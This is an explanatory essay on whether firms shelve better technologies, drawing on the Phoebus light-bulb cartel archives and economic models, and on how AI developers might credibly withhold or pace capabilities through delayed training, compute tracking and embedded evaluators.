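# Do Firms Shelve Better Technologies, and Could AI Developers Credibly Withhold Capabilities?

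## What it means to suppress or withhold a technology

Technology suppression means keeping a better product from users to protect existing profits. Scholars have written about it since at least the 1930s, and makers of light bulbs, cars, drugs and cigarettes have been accused of it. A related question came up about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly said that the industry should slow its own progress.

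In 1924 the major light-bulb manufacturers formed the Phoebus cartel, an agreement among rivals to limit competition. It limited household bulbs to 1,000 hours of life and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer, according to a summary in Electronic Design (2014). In September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A cartel and a safety agreement can look alike from outside because in both, competitors agree to do less than they could, so distinguishing them requires careful definitions.

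### Shelving, suppression, withholding and restraint

Shelving is the broadest term. A firm shelves a technology when it controls a working version and chooses not to bring it to market, for whatever reason.

Suppression, a narrower term, means shelving, degrading or blocking a technology that would have served users better, to protect existing profits. Degrading is included because a firm can keep selling a product but make it worse, as the light bulb makers allegedly did. Blocking covers using patents or lawsuits to keep someone else's product off the market.

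The legal scholar Kurt Saunders and the technology researcher Linda Levine draw a similar line in *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2004), which describes suppression as the non-use of a developed technology by those who control it. They accept that a firm may leave an invention unused out of "sound business judgment", and criticize only owners who also refuse to license it to others for anticompetitive reasons. The definition therefore depends a good deal on motive, which is the hardest part for an outsider to establish.

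An AI developer withholds a capability, the equivalent of shelving a technology, when it does not train, release or publish something it could. As with shelving, the term does not imply a particular motive. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far) might withhold a model because it would help criminals break into computers, because it costs too much to run, or because secrecy keeps rivals behind.

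Coordinated restraint means that rivals agree, openly or tacitly, to hold back a technology or slow its development. The bulb cartel fits this definition, and so would an AI slowdown, even one agreed for good reasons. AI companies usually call the slowdown they discuss "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He specified that pacing does not mean a halt to training.

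It can be hard to tell whether firms are acting alone or together. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each lab to individually adopt "common limits" on its models. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Rivals that see one another adopt the same limit may never have agreed to anything, but the effect on the pace of AI could be much the same as if they had.

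### Four acts that look alike

When a product fails to appear, any of four things may have happened.

A single firm may have shelved its own invention. Saunders and Levine mention the Romanoff Caviar Company, which developed a synthetic caviar that would have sold for a quarter of the price of the best real caviar. Romanoff apparently never marketed it, to avoid competing with its own main product.

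A firm may instead buy a rival, or a rival's project, to shut it down, which economists call a killer acquisition. This differs from Romanoff's decision because the technology first belonged to someone with a strong incentive to bring it to market.

Rivals may have agreed to hold the technology back, which requires each to trust the others not to break the agreement.

Firms often drop products that would not have sold. This is not suppression, though the inventor may disagree.

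The four leave different kinds of evidence. An internal memo can establish why one company shelved its own product. Acquisitions appear in merger filings and in data on which projects continued after the sale. Agreements tend to be discovered through minutes, letters or a member who discloses them.

Some real cases fit more than one category. Saunders and Levine describe the XA, a "safer" cigarette, relying largely on a complaint that the City of San Francisco filed against the tobacco industry. In the 1960s, researchers at the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers believed that they had identified the cancer-causing constituents of smoke and found a way to remove them. Liggett patented the process but never sold the cigarette, both because a safer cigarette would imply that its other cigarettes were unsafe and because a competitor had threatened it. James Mold, Liggett's assistant research director,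 said someone at Philip Morris had told Liggett's president that Philip Morris would "clobber" the company if the XA went on sale. By this account, the threat was backed by an industry agreement not to disclose bad news about smoking and health, so Liggett was both protecting its own sales and complying with a pact among rivals.

### Five tests for a claim of suppression

Saunders and Levine collected forty documented cases and studied twenty of them closely. They did not try to judge whether the technologies were superior or marketable, or to trace whether anyone commercialised them elsewhere, which they reasonably say would have taken a very long time. As a result, their survey includes Charles Pogue's carburettor, which admirers in 1936 believed could take a car more than 200 miles on a gallon of petrol, alongside cases backed by sworn testimony. Such a collection can show that firms leave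 inventions unused, but not that users lost anything by it.

A stronger claim has to pass five tests:

1. The technology worked. A patent or a newspaper account of a test drive is weak evidence here; independent measurements, or a product in regular use, are much better.
2. It was better for users at its full cost, counting price, running costs, safety and anything it made worse.
3. Someone who could have brought it to market chose to hold it back.
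4. A document or data shows why. The document might be a memo or a set of minutes. Where no memo survives, a pattern across many firms can sometimes do the job.
5. Ordinary commercial failure does not explain the outcome.

The full-cost test rules out more alleged cases of suppression than one might expect. The economics blog post *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (Conversable Economist, 2014) points out that clear-cut examples of firms lowering quality to sell more are hard to find. Markets usually offer both cheap, low-quality products and expensive, better ones, and buyers' choices strongly affect what firms make, so a product that wears out quickly may just be the cheaper option.

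According to Saunders and Levine, a technology can fail commercially because economic conditions change, demand fades, production costs are high or something newer arrives. They say the early electric car lost to the petrol engine because petrol engines cost less and performed better, an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy.

Liggett's cigarette, the XA, fits these criteria fairly well. The company plainly chose not to sell it, Mold's testimony supplies a motive, and Liggett officials thought the product commercially viable. The evidence that it worked is weaker. It came from two decades of research that relied on mice, and nobody found out whether smokers of the XA would have developed fewer cancers.

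Another of Saunders and Levine's examples is weaker. A scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a protein that helped the anaemia drug EPO stay in the body, so that patients would need less of it. The laboratory offered the invention to Amgen, which held the main EPO patents, and Amgen declined. The evidence of motive is an unofficial remark by the laboratory's licensing officer, who said Amgen feared for its market. That may be right, but it is a disappointed seller's explanation, and it does not rule out the ordinary reasons for turning down an unproven product.

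A bulb maker accused of suppressing a technology denies it, whereas an AI developer that wants credit for caution will often announce that it has withheld one. Sceptics then have to ask whether the developer had anything to withhold, since it may describe a delay as restraint when it was short of chips or a training run had gone badly. The test of ordinary commercial failure therefore applies to AI almost unchanged. The test of full cost becomes harder to apply, because a model that pleases its users can also harm people who never use it.

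### Three ways an AI developer can withhold

The most thorough way to withhold a capability is not to train the model, because then nobody, including the developer, has it. In November 2026, Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend), as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

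A developer that doesn't release a model still has it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Release comes in degrees: a company can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to chosen customers, sell access to everyone, or make it an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A model kept inside the company can still write code and run experiments there, so the developer's research may continue at full speed even though customers can't use the model.

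A firm that does not publish a method keeps that knowledge from rivals, whether or not it releases the product to the public. The clearest example comes from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions would look the same whether their purpose was safety or commercial advantage.

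If a developer decides not to train a model, outsiders can see only the announcement of that decision and perhaps a later gap between products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside frontier AI companies. It proposes that they publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power.

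Another candidate measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns from a large body of text. The loss measures how well the raw model compresses text, and lower is better. Labs rarely share their pretraining losses, as Kaplan notes, though OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve in late 2026. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A developer could therefore stop at an agreed loss and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

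In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose tracking how AI companies use their computing power. Each company would log every workload in GPU-hours (the running time of its AI chips), along with details such as the user, the type of chip and the model. It would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research uses 66% of computing power without pacing and 20% with it. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is for a proposed system, and a working one might do worse.

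A withheld release is easier to check because anyone can see that a model is not on sale, though outsiders cannot see how capable it is or what the company's own staff do with it. An unpublished method is harder to check, because people seldom know it exists. METR's readers learned about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

A developer withholds a capability credibly when outsiders have good reason to believe that it is holding back now and will continue even when doing so becomes expensive. A promise to "be careful" is not credible in this sense because nobody could tell when the company had broken it. The commitment has to be specific, outsiders have to be able to detect a breach, and the company has to lose more from a breach than it gains.

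A developer's promise to withhold a technology is a little more credible if the developer gives something up at the start. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if a rival pulled ahead and the pause had no end date.

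Amodei relies mainly on embedded evaluators for detection. These are outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company, who check that it keeps its safety commitments. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September 2026 and that the work had begun by November. METR's experience suggests a limit to what such access can achieve. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them, and it said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is probably an improvement, but it still can't check the conclusions for itself.

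### What competition law forbids

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, treats a firm acting alone far more leniently than rivals acting together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal without proof of their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, so other benefits, such as public safety, do not straightforwardly count. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it lists limiting technical development as an example. It exempts agreements that promote technical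 or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and competition is not eliminated. Both sets of rules apply only to coordination, so they normally do not cover a company that independently decides to slow down. Even the subscribers who sued the four AI companies accept that each may slow down individually and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption.

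## When shelving a better product pays: the economic theory

Competition law mostly lets a firm shelve its own inventions. Why a firm would want to is less obvious, since a better product normally sells for more. Economic theory explains this fairly precisely, and an example with invented figures illustrates most of the explanation.

An incumbent, meaning a firm already established in a market, earns 100 a year from its existing product. With a new product it would earn 120 a year, before launch costs of 30 a year. An entrant, a firm with nothing on sale in this market yet, could launch the new product instead. It would earn 70 before the same launch costs, and the competition would cut the incumbent's earnings to 10. After launch costs, the possible outcomes are:

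| What happens | Incumbent | Entrant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The incumbent launches | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The entrant launches | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The two firms together earn most when the new product stays off the market.

### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from an invention that cuts the cost of making each unit of a good from c to c′. A monopolist whose profit rises from P to P′ gains only the difference, P′ − P. The outside inventor, who has no earlier profit to subtract, licenses the method to a competitive industry and collects a royalty on every unit. If the saving is so large that the old method can no longer compete, the royalties equal P′, and the monopolist's incentive is smaller by exactly P.

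If the saving is smaller, the inventor cannot charge a royalty of more than c − c′ per unit, because producers would go back to the old method. Arrow showed that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, because a competitive industry sells more units and the inventor collects the royalty on each one.

Economists call this the replacement effect, because the new product replaces sales the incumbent already had. In the example, launching would bring the incumbent an extra 20 and cost it 30, so it would shelve the product even if it had no rival. A firm with no existing sales that could earn the same 120 would make a profit of 90 after the launch cost.

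Arrow's result concerns cheaper ways to make the same good, and it applies to new products only with some care. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) points out that a monopolist can sell the old and new products side by side and charge keen buyers more for the new one. If selling both brought the incumbent 140 instead of 120, it would net 110 and launch the new product.

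### Outbidding the entrant

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, so it faced no threat of entry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, which Gilbert's survey summarises, a monopolist and a would-be competitor both invest in research to win a patent, and the patent goes to whichever spends more, as in an auction.

In the example, the entrant will bid up to 40, which is what the project is worth to it after launch costs. If the entrant wins, the incumbent's earnings would fall from 100 to 10, so the incumbent can bid up to 90. Once the incumbent has won, it shelves the product, because it makes 100 by leaving the patent unused and only 90 by launching.

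The incumbent's advantage in the bidding is 50, the gap between what one owner would earn from the market and what the two firms would earn together as competitors. Gilbert calls this gap the "efficiency effect", a term he takes from the economist Jean Tirole. It is efficient only for the firms, since competition would have passed some of that money to buyers through lower prices.

Norbäck and colleagues (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing that an incumbent may patent a technology it never uses, purely to keep others out. Creane and Miyagiwa note in *Forgoing invention to deter entry* that the monopolist in that model may patent a technology inferior to the one it already has. An unused patent is therefore weak evidence that users missed out on a better product, although they may still have missed out on competition.

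Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research wins the race and the two then bargain. In the example, any price between 40 and 90 leaves both better off than competing. Salant saw no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy the entrant's patent than to expect the entrant to buy the incumbent's business. The entrant could pay between 10 and 60 for that business, and would then shelve the new product for the same reason. Bargaining changes who does the research and who gets the money, but one firm still ends up with the whole market.

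Licensing would not bring the product to market here either. Suppose the incumbent bought the patent and licensed it to the entrant, with a royalty high enough to stop prices falling. Together they could make at most 90, the same as a single seller, while shelving the product yields 100. Licensing would be more profitable only if the licensee could launch for less than 20. An owner with a market to protect might therefore turn down even a generous offer for a licence.

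Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the bigger spender wins for certain. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated invention as uncertain and concluded instead that the incumbent invests less than its challenger, and so wins the patent less than half the time. Gilbert traces the result to the replacement effect. While a challenger seems unlikely to succeed, the incumbent gains little by inventing something that displaces its own product. This reasoning works best when the invention makes the old technology uncompetitive. Gilbert reports that when the old product remains a close substitute, it is easy to construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

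An incumbent that loses the race can still buy the winner, or it can buy a promising contender before the race ends. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) combine the replacement and efficiency effects in a model of an incumbent that buys a start-up with an unfinished project. In their model, the incumbent may buy the project to end it even when the project is better than its own product, and even when it could develop the project more easily than the start-up could. The incumbent has this motive only if the two products overlap, because otherwise the project would not take sales from its own product. The motive is weaker if the incumbent already has competitors or soon will. Cunningham and colleagues also found this effect of competition in data on drug development.

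### More than one inventor

Now suppose several inventors have developed the new product independently. Each will demand at least 40, because an inventor who refuses to sell while the others accept can launch alone and earn that much. The incumbent still has only 90 to protect, so buying out two inventors for 80 is profitable but buying out three for 120 is not. Buying out only two of the three wouldn't help, since the third would launch anyway.

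Even two inventors may be too many to buy out. The last one to sell can hold out for more than 40, and if people heard that an incumbent pays inventors not to launch products, others would come forward hoping to be paid too. Once entry is certain, the incumbent loses its 100 whatever it does, so it no longer has its main reason for holding back its own version.

### The general conditions

Let M be the incumbent's profit today, N its earnings with the new product and D its profit after entry. Let E be the entrant's earnings, F the launch cost and k the number of independent inventors. Buying the product and shelving it pays when:

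- E > F. Otherwise the entrant would not launch and there is no threat to buy off. Here, 70 is more than 30.
- M > N − F. Otherwise the incumbent would launch the product itself. Here, 100 is more than 90.
- M − D > k(E − F). Otherwise the buyouts cost more than they protect. Here, 90 is more than 40k only if k is one or two.

Market power makes M − D large. The incumbent has less profit to defend if it already competes with several similar firms or if buyers can easily switch to something else. Gilbert cites a 1985 result by Vickers that, in such industries, a small cost-saving invention is worth more to a newcomer than to any existing firm.

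Exclusive control keeps k low. A patent helps only to the extent that others cannot invent around it, and Gilbert notes that patents give little protection in many industries.

A high launch cost makes shelving more attractive, but only up to a point. In the example, shelving pays only if the cost is between 20 and 70. Below 20, the incumbent buys the product and sells it, and above 70, nobody would launch it, so the incumbent has no one to buy out. Within that range, a higher cost also lowers the price inventors will accept. At 45, each of the three inventors would accept 25, and the incumbent could afford to buy them all out.

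The entrant also needs the money to launch. Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2022), in *Shelving or developing?*, show that a takeover can end a start-up's project but can also bring to market a project that the start-up could not have financed. They favour a merger policy that commits to blocking high-price takeovers, even though some of these would be beneficial.

Creane and Miyagiwa describe a way to deter entry without buying anything. Their monopolist can adopt a technology that is cheaper on average and costs nothing to develop, while the entrant can use only the monopolist's old technology, perhaps because the patent has expired. Production costs fluctuate differently under each technology. If the monopolist keeps the old one, the two firms' costs rise and fall together, so the monopolist expands in the same low-cost years when the entrant would like to, which reduces the entrant's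 profits in those years.

In their basic model, fluctuations in the old technology's cost, with variance σ², add σ²/4 to the entrant's average profit if the monopolist switches to the new technology, but only σ²/9 if it does not. That difference can be enough to make entry unprofitable, in which case the monopolist gains by keeping the worse technology. The strategy works only when the cost of entering is neither very high nor very low, and when the new technology's cost advantage is small compared with the fluctuations, so it could explain why a firm passes up a modest improvement but hardly a revolutionary one.

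### Products made to wear out

A firm can also degrade a product it still sells, most obviously by making it wear out sooner so that customers have to replace it. But buyers pay less for a product that wears out sooner. The economist Peter Swan worked out the consequences of this in the early 1970s, as Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*.

Suppose buyers care only about hours of light, and a 1,000-hour bulb costs 1 to make while a 2,000-hour bulb costs 1.50. Buyers will pay the same for 2,000 hours from one long-lived bulb as from two short-lived ones, so the maker saves 0.50 by supplying the long-lived bulb. A monopolist will limit the total hours it sells to keep the price up, but it profits most by producing those hours as cheaply as possible. In Swan's model, it therefore overcharges its customers but chooses an efficient product life, often the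 same one a competitive industry would choose.

Waldman questions this result mainly because it assumes that some number of used units is a perfect substitute for a new one. That is plainly wrong for cars, refrigerators and toasters, though it is probably closer to true for light bulbs.

Bulow (1986), in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, identified a different problem, which remains even if used units are perfect substitutes for new ones and buyers are fully informed. A monopolist that sells durable goods must later compete with the units it has already sold. Next year it will be tempted to cut its price to sell more, because its customers will bear the loss in value of the units it sold this year. Customers foresee this and pay less today. If the units wear out sooner, fewer of them remain next year to hold down the price, and this year's customers have less to lose.

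Bulow gives a two-period numerical example. The price in each period is 100 minus the number of units in use. A unit made in the first period costs 20 however long it lasts, and a unit made in the second costs 10. A monopolist that rents out its output makes 45 units that last for both periods and earns 4,050. A monopolist that has to sell makes 40 units, designs them so that only half survive into the second period, and earns 3,725. Shortening their lives saves nothing on production, but if all the units lasted, the most it could earn on the same assumptions is 3,645.

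Buyers in this illustration gain more when the firm sells short-lived goods (2,312.50) than when it rents (2,025), because it puts more units on the market when it sells. Compared with renting, selling short-lived goods reduces the firm's profit by slightly more than it increases buyers' gains.

Competition gives firms a reason to make their products last, because units that customers already own leave less room for a rival's new ones. In another of Bulow's examples, where longer-lasting products cost no more to make, a monopolist makes none of its output last into the second period. With two competing firms, 60% survives, and the share approaches 100% as more firms join. But each firm's long-lasting goods reduce the others' profits, so Bulow concludes that firms could generally gain by agreeing to shorten product lives, even if they could not agree on prices.

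Bulow's evidence is indirect. In theory, a monopolist should prefer renting to selling and should shift toward selling as competition grows. Sales rose from 27% of IBM's revenue in 1970 to 58% in 1983, and from 22% to 46% at Xerox, as both companies faced more competition. Bulow acknowledges that changes in tax law may explain some of the increase. Waldman suspects that overselling is uncommon in practice because firms can often commit to future prices through contracts or reputation. He thinks commitments about research spending and new products are much harder to make.

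### What the theory leaves open

None of these models can show how often the conditions hold. The figures in the example are invented, and a modest change reverses the outcome. If the new product would earn the incumbent 135 instead of 120, the incumbent buys it and launches it. An outsider could not tell the two cases apart on the day of the purchase. Gilbert argues that economists have plenty of models with clear predictions, and that the hard part is knowing which one fits a given market.

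The overall harm to users from shelving is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the prospect of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start projects they otherwise wouldn't, but may also steer them towards projects an incumbent would pay to stop.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Some of the conditions hold for AI. A developer's new model takes customers from its own older one, so the replacement effect applies. Before training, most of the launch cost is still unspent, and a developer with a comfortable lead might well decide that a better model is not worth the expense. After training, the remaining cost of release may be small unless the model is expensive to run. Under the theory, a developer therefore has more reason not to train a model than to shelve a finished one.

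Exclusive control is much harder to achieve. Arrow observed that using information productively reveals at least part of it, that employees take knowledge with them when they change firms, and that legal protection is only a partial barrier. Several companies can build similar models, usually within a few months of one another according to Amodei, so AI looks more like the case with three or more inventors than the case with one. A developer that held back a finished model to protect its existing sales would probably lose many of those sales to a rival within months. If a developer does hold a model back while close competitors release theirs, it more likely has some other motive.

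Secrecy can lengthen a lead, which may be one reason Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. But a secret protects its owner only until someone else finds the same method, and the owner cannot buy out a competitor it does not know about.

Bulow's reason for shortening product lives hardly applies to a developer that rents out access to its models, since the developer can withdraw an old model at any time. But users can run open-weight models indefinitely, so each one competes with everything its developer releases later. This gives the developer a commercial reason to keep its best weights private.

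Developers that could not afford to buy one another out might instead agree not to launch. Nobody would have to pay an inventor 40, but each developer could gain by launching while the others waited.

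## The light bulb cartel: what the archives show

The Phoebus cartel is the best-known attempt by rivals to shorten the life of their products together, which Bulow's theory suggests would be profitable. It is unusually well documented because the business correspondence of one member, the German lamp maker Osram, survives in a Berlin archive. Krajewski (2014) used those files in *Fehler-Planungen* to show how the members shortened the life of their bulbs. It is harder to establish whether their customers ended up worse off.

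### Founding and membership

Lamp makers had been dividing up markets for decades before Phoebus. *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (Bright 1949) traces the cartel back to an association that continental European producers formed in 1894. The First World War ended their agreements and left many countries with extra factory capacity. In 1921 Osram encouraged the creation of a new union to regulate prices. When it broke down in 1924, the leading makers negotiated a stricter agreement.

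The founders signed the cartel agreement in Geneva on 24 December 1924. They included Osram, Philips of the Netherlands, Compagnie des Lampes of France and Tungsram of Hungary. The main British makers became full members in about 1925. A Swiss company, Phoebus S.A., administered the agreement. Bright estimates that the cartel controlled 80% to 90% of Europe's lamp production until the Second World War.

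The cartel did not hide its existence. In 1932 William Meinhardt, the Osram director who had initiated it, published a book about the cartel, claiming that it benefited consumers. But Krajewski points out that Meinhardt left out the committee that worked on limiting bulb life.

General Electric (GE), the dominant American maker, helped set up the agreement but never officially joined. A British subsidiary acted for it. GE licensed its patents to the main foreign producers, each for a specified territory, and in return they stayed out of the United States. It also owned shares in most of them, including, at the end of 1940, 21% of Osram, 12% of Philips and 41% of the ordinary shares of Associated Electrical Industries, a British member. Bright concludes that GE behaved as if it were a member.

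### Quotas, tests and fines

Each member kept its home market and received a fixed share of a common market, based on its sales in the year to June 1923. Tungsram, for example, had Hungary to itself and about 25% of the European market. A member that exceeded its share had to compensate the others, and a fund of members' deposits guaranteed the payment.

Members also agreed to share patents and technical knowledge without restriction, and sent delegations to inspect one another's laboratories. This gave users at least one clear benefit, a standard screw base that is still in use. But the exchange produced fewer new products than one might expect. According to Bright, GE acquired 144 patents from Philips and Osram between 1923 and 1939 and used only 13 of them in the United States.

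At a meeting in Paris in February 1925, the members set the standard life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours. They formed a "1,000 Hour Life Committee" to work out how to achieve it, and forbade one another to advertise or guarantee any other figure. Each factory had to test its bulbs and send Phoebus the results with a random sample of the bulbs, which a central laboratory in Switzerland tested again.

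In March 1928 the board adopted a scale of fines for the year ending in June 1929:

| Average life of a member's bulbs | Fine per 1,000 bulbs sold (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|
| Under 600 hours | 20 |
| 600–799 hours | 5 |
| 800–1,750 hours | None |
| 1,751–2,000 hours | 20 |
| 2,001–2,500 hours | 50 |
| 2,501–3,000 hours | 100 |
| Over 3,000 hours | 200 |

The limit for later years was 1,500 hours, so a member's bulbs could exceed the 1,000-hour standard by half without a fine. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that the cartel fined any member whose bulbs lasted more than 1,000 hours. The cartel also fined members for short-lived bulbs, which lends some support to the claim that it was protecting quality. But the heaviest fine for a bulb that lasted too long was ten times the heaviest fine for one that failed too soon.

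The cartel did fine its members. In the first year, five companies owed a total of 304,000 francs on vacuum bulbs, and fines on gas-filled bulbs came to 205,000 francs. In the second year, fines were 156,000 francs on vacuum bulbs and 483,000 francs on gas-filled bulbs. Some of these fines may have been for bulbs that failed too early, since Krajewski thinks the newer gas-filled type may not always have reached the standard.

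The members argued at length about how to measure the life of a bulb. In 1927 Osram's factories reported an average of 1,460 hours for their gas-filled bulbs, while the central laboratory got 1,170. AI developers that wanted to enforce a common limit on capabilities would have a much harder time measuring them, since anyone can test a bulb by leaving it on until it burns out.

Some members got around the limit by selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage than their customers had, which made the bulbs last much longer. Phoebus noticed this in its voltage statistics. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained in a letter to an executive at GE's international subsidiary that this was "a very dangerous practice". He wrote that after all their efforts "to emerge from a period of long life lamps", the members must not sink back into it. Conversable Economist reproduces the letter from an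 article by Krajewski in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

Philips was even plainer about the motive in a memo it submitted in March 1928. It calculated that each extra 10 hours of bulb life would reduce the members' sales by about 1%, or four million bulbs.

### How far bulb life fell

Published accounts disagree about how long bulbs lasted before the cartel. Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel* gives 2,500 hours, while Electronic Design's *Now It Comes to Light* (2014) gives 1,500 to 2,000 hours. Both figures come from Krajewski, who writes in the German article that bulbs had customarily lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours and that the technology could easily achieve 2,500 hours or more by the late 1920s.

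The lower range is the right starting point for judging what users lost, and it also fits the cartel's own measurements. The average life of a standard bulb from members' factories fell by a third, from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34. From 1932–33, no factory's average exceeded 1,500 hours. The cartel achieved most of the reduction it wanted, although the average was still a fifth above the official standard.

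Machines were replacing the last of the handwork in bulb factories during these years, which made bulbs more uniform. Krajewski accepts that this partly explains why bulb life converged across factories, but points out that the makers could have converged on a longer life.

Sales rose from 335.7 million bulbs in 1926–27 to 420.8 million four years later. Homes and businesses were also using more electric light, so shorter bulb lives don't explain the whole increase.

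### The British inquiry of 1951

In 1951, Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission rejected the charge that the cartel had deliberately shortened bulb life, calling it "misconceived". In the passage reproduced on Wikipedia, the Commission said that makers had designed ordinary bulbs for an average minimum life of 1,000 hours before the Phoebus agreement and still did so. It said any standard had to be a compromise because no single life could suit every user. Representatives of the British Standards Institution and the British Electricity Authority, and most of the manufacturers, testified that 1,000 hours was the best compromise available. No one gave the Commission contrary evidence or even made the allegation in testimony.

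This deserves some weight because neither the standards body nor the electricity authority made bulbs, and the Commission was willing to criticise the companies that did. Peter Thorneycroft, the trade minister, summarised its findings in Parliament (Hansard, 1951). Members of the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association, who supplied about 60% of British lamps, agreed on common prices, penalised one another for exceeding sales quotas and barred wholesalers who sold their lamps from selling anyone else's. The Commission judged that prices and profits had been "unduly high" before the war but were now mostly moderate. It recommended ending the quotas and the exclusive dealing.

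American experience also supports the Commission's view that the 1,000-hour figure predates Phoebus. According to Bright, GE and its licensees had rated most of their ordinary bulbs at 1,000 hours since 1911, because of practical experience with the new tungsten filaments.

But the Commission's reasoning does not account for the maximum life that Phoebus added. A minimum average of 1,000 hours is compatible with bulbs that last 1,800. The British association also set a maximum, vetoing lamps with more than a specified life, according to The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951). The Commission also relied on what witnesses told it, and manufacturers had little reason to volunteer letters like Anton Philips's. Its verdict is good evidence that 1,000 hours was a defensible standard, but the cartel members' own correspondence is better evidence of why they enforced it.

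When the Commission returned to the subject in 1968, it hoped that at least one manufacturer would reconsider selling long-life bulbs to the public, but it made no formal recommendation (Hansard 1968). Arthur Lewis, a member of Parliament, took the report to show that makers could double a bulb's life at no additional cost (Hansard, *Long Life Electric Lamps*). But doubling a bulb's life would have raised the cost of using it, even if it did not raise the cost of making it.

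### The trade-off between life and light

An incandescent bulb produces light by heating a tungsten wire. A hotter wire turns more of its energy into visible light, but the tungsten evaporates faster, so the bulb fails sooner. For small changes around the normal voltage, a bulb's lifetime is roughly proportional to its voltage raised to the power −13, its light output to the voltage raised to 3.4, and its electricity use to the voltage raised to 1.6.

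Running a bulb at 95% of its rated voltage therefore has these effects:

- Its life is multiplied by 0.95⁻¹³, or about 1.95.
- Its light falls to 0.95³·⁴, or 84% of normal.
- Its electricity use falls to 0.95¹·⁶, or 92% of normal.

Light output falls more than electricity use does, so each unit of light takes about 10% more electricity. A maker can get the same result at full voltage by designing the filament to run cooler. The bulb in Livermore, California, that has lasted more than a century is correspondingly dim.

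Bright's figures provide a check on these rules. In 1933 GE cut the rated life of its 100-watt bulb from 1,000 hours to 750. The rules predict a rise in efficiency of about 4%, from 14.4 lumens per watt (a lumen is a unit of light) to 15.0, and it actually rose to 14.9.

Now consider a buyer choosing between a standard 60-watt bulb and a version that lasts almost twice as long. To compare them fairly, both have to supply the same total amount of light:

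| | Standard bulb | Long-life bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Bulbs needed | 1 | 0.61 |
| Electricity needed | 60 kWh | 65.8 kWh |

The long-life design saves 0.39 of a bulb but uses 5.8 kWh more electricity, so it saves money only if a bulb costs more than about 15 kWh of electricity. That is a quarter of what a standard bulb uses in its lifetime. The threshold rises with wattage, from about 4 kWh for a 15-watt bulb to about 25 kWh for a 100-watt one.

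American households paid roughly 7 cents per kWh in the mid-1920s and 5 cents in the mid-1930s. At those rates, a longer life would have paid for itself only if a 60-watt bulb cost at least about a dollar in the mid-1920s, or 75 cents in the mid-1930s. Ordinary bulbs cost less than half as much. Even a special 100-watt bulb with a silvered bowl, which GE introduced in 1936, cost 70 cents, well below its threshold of $1.25.

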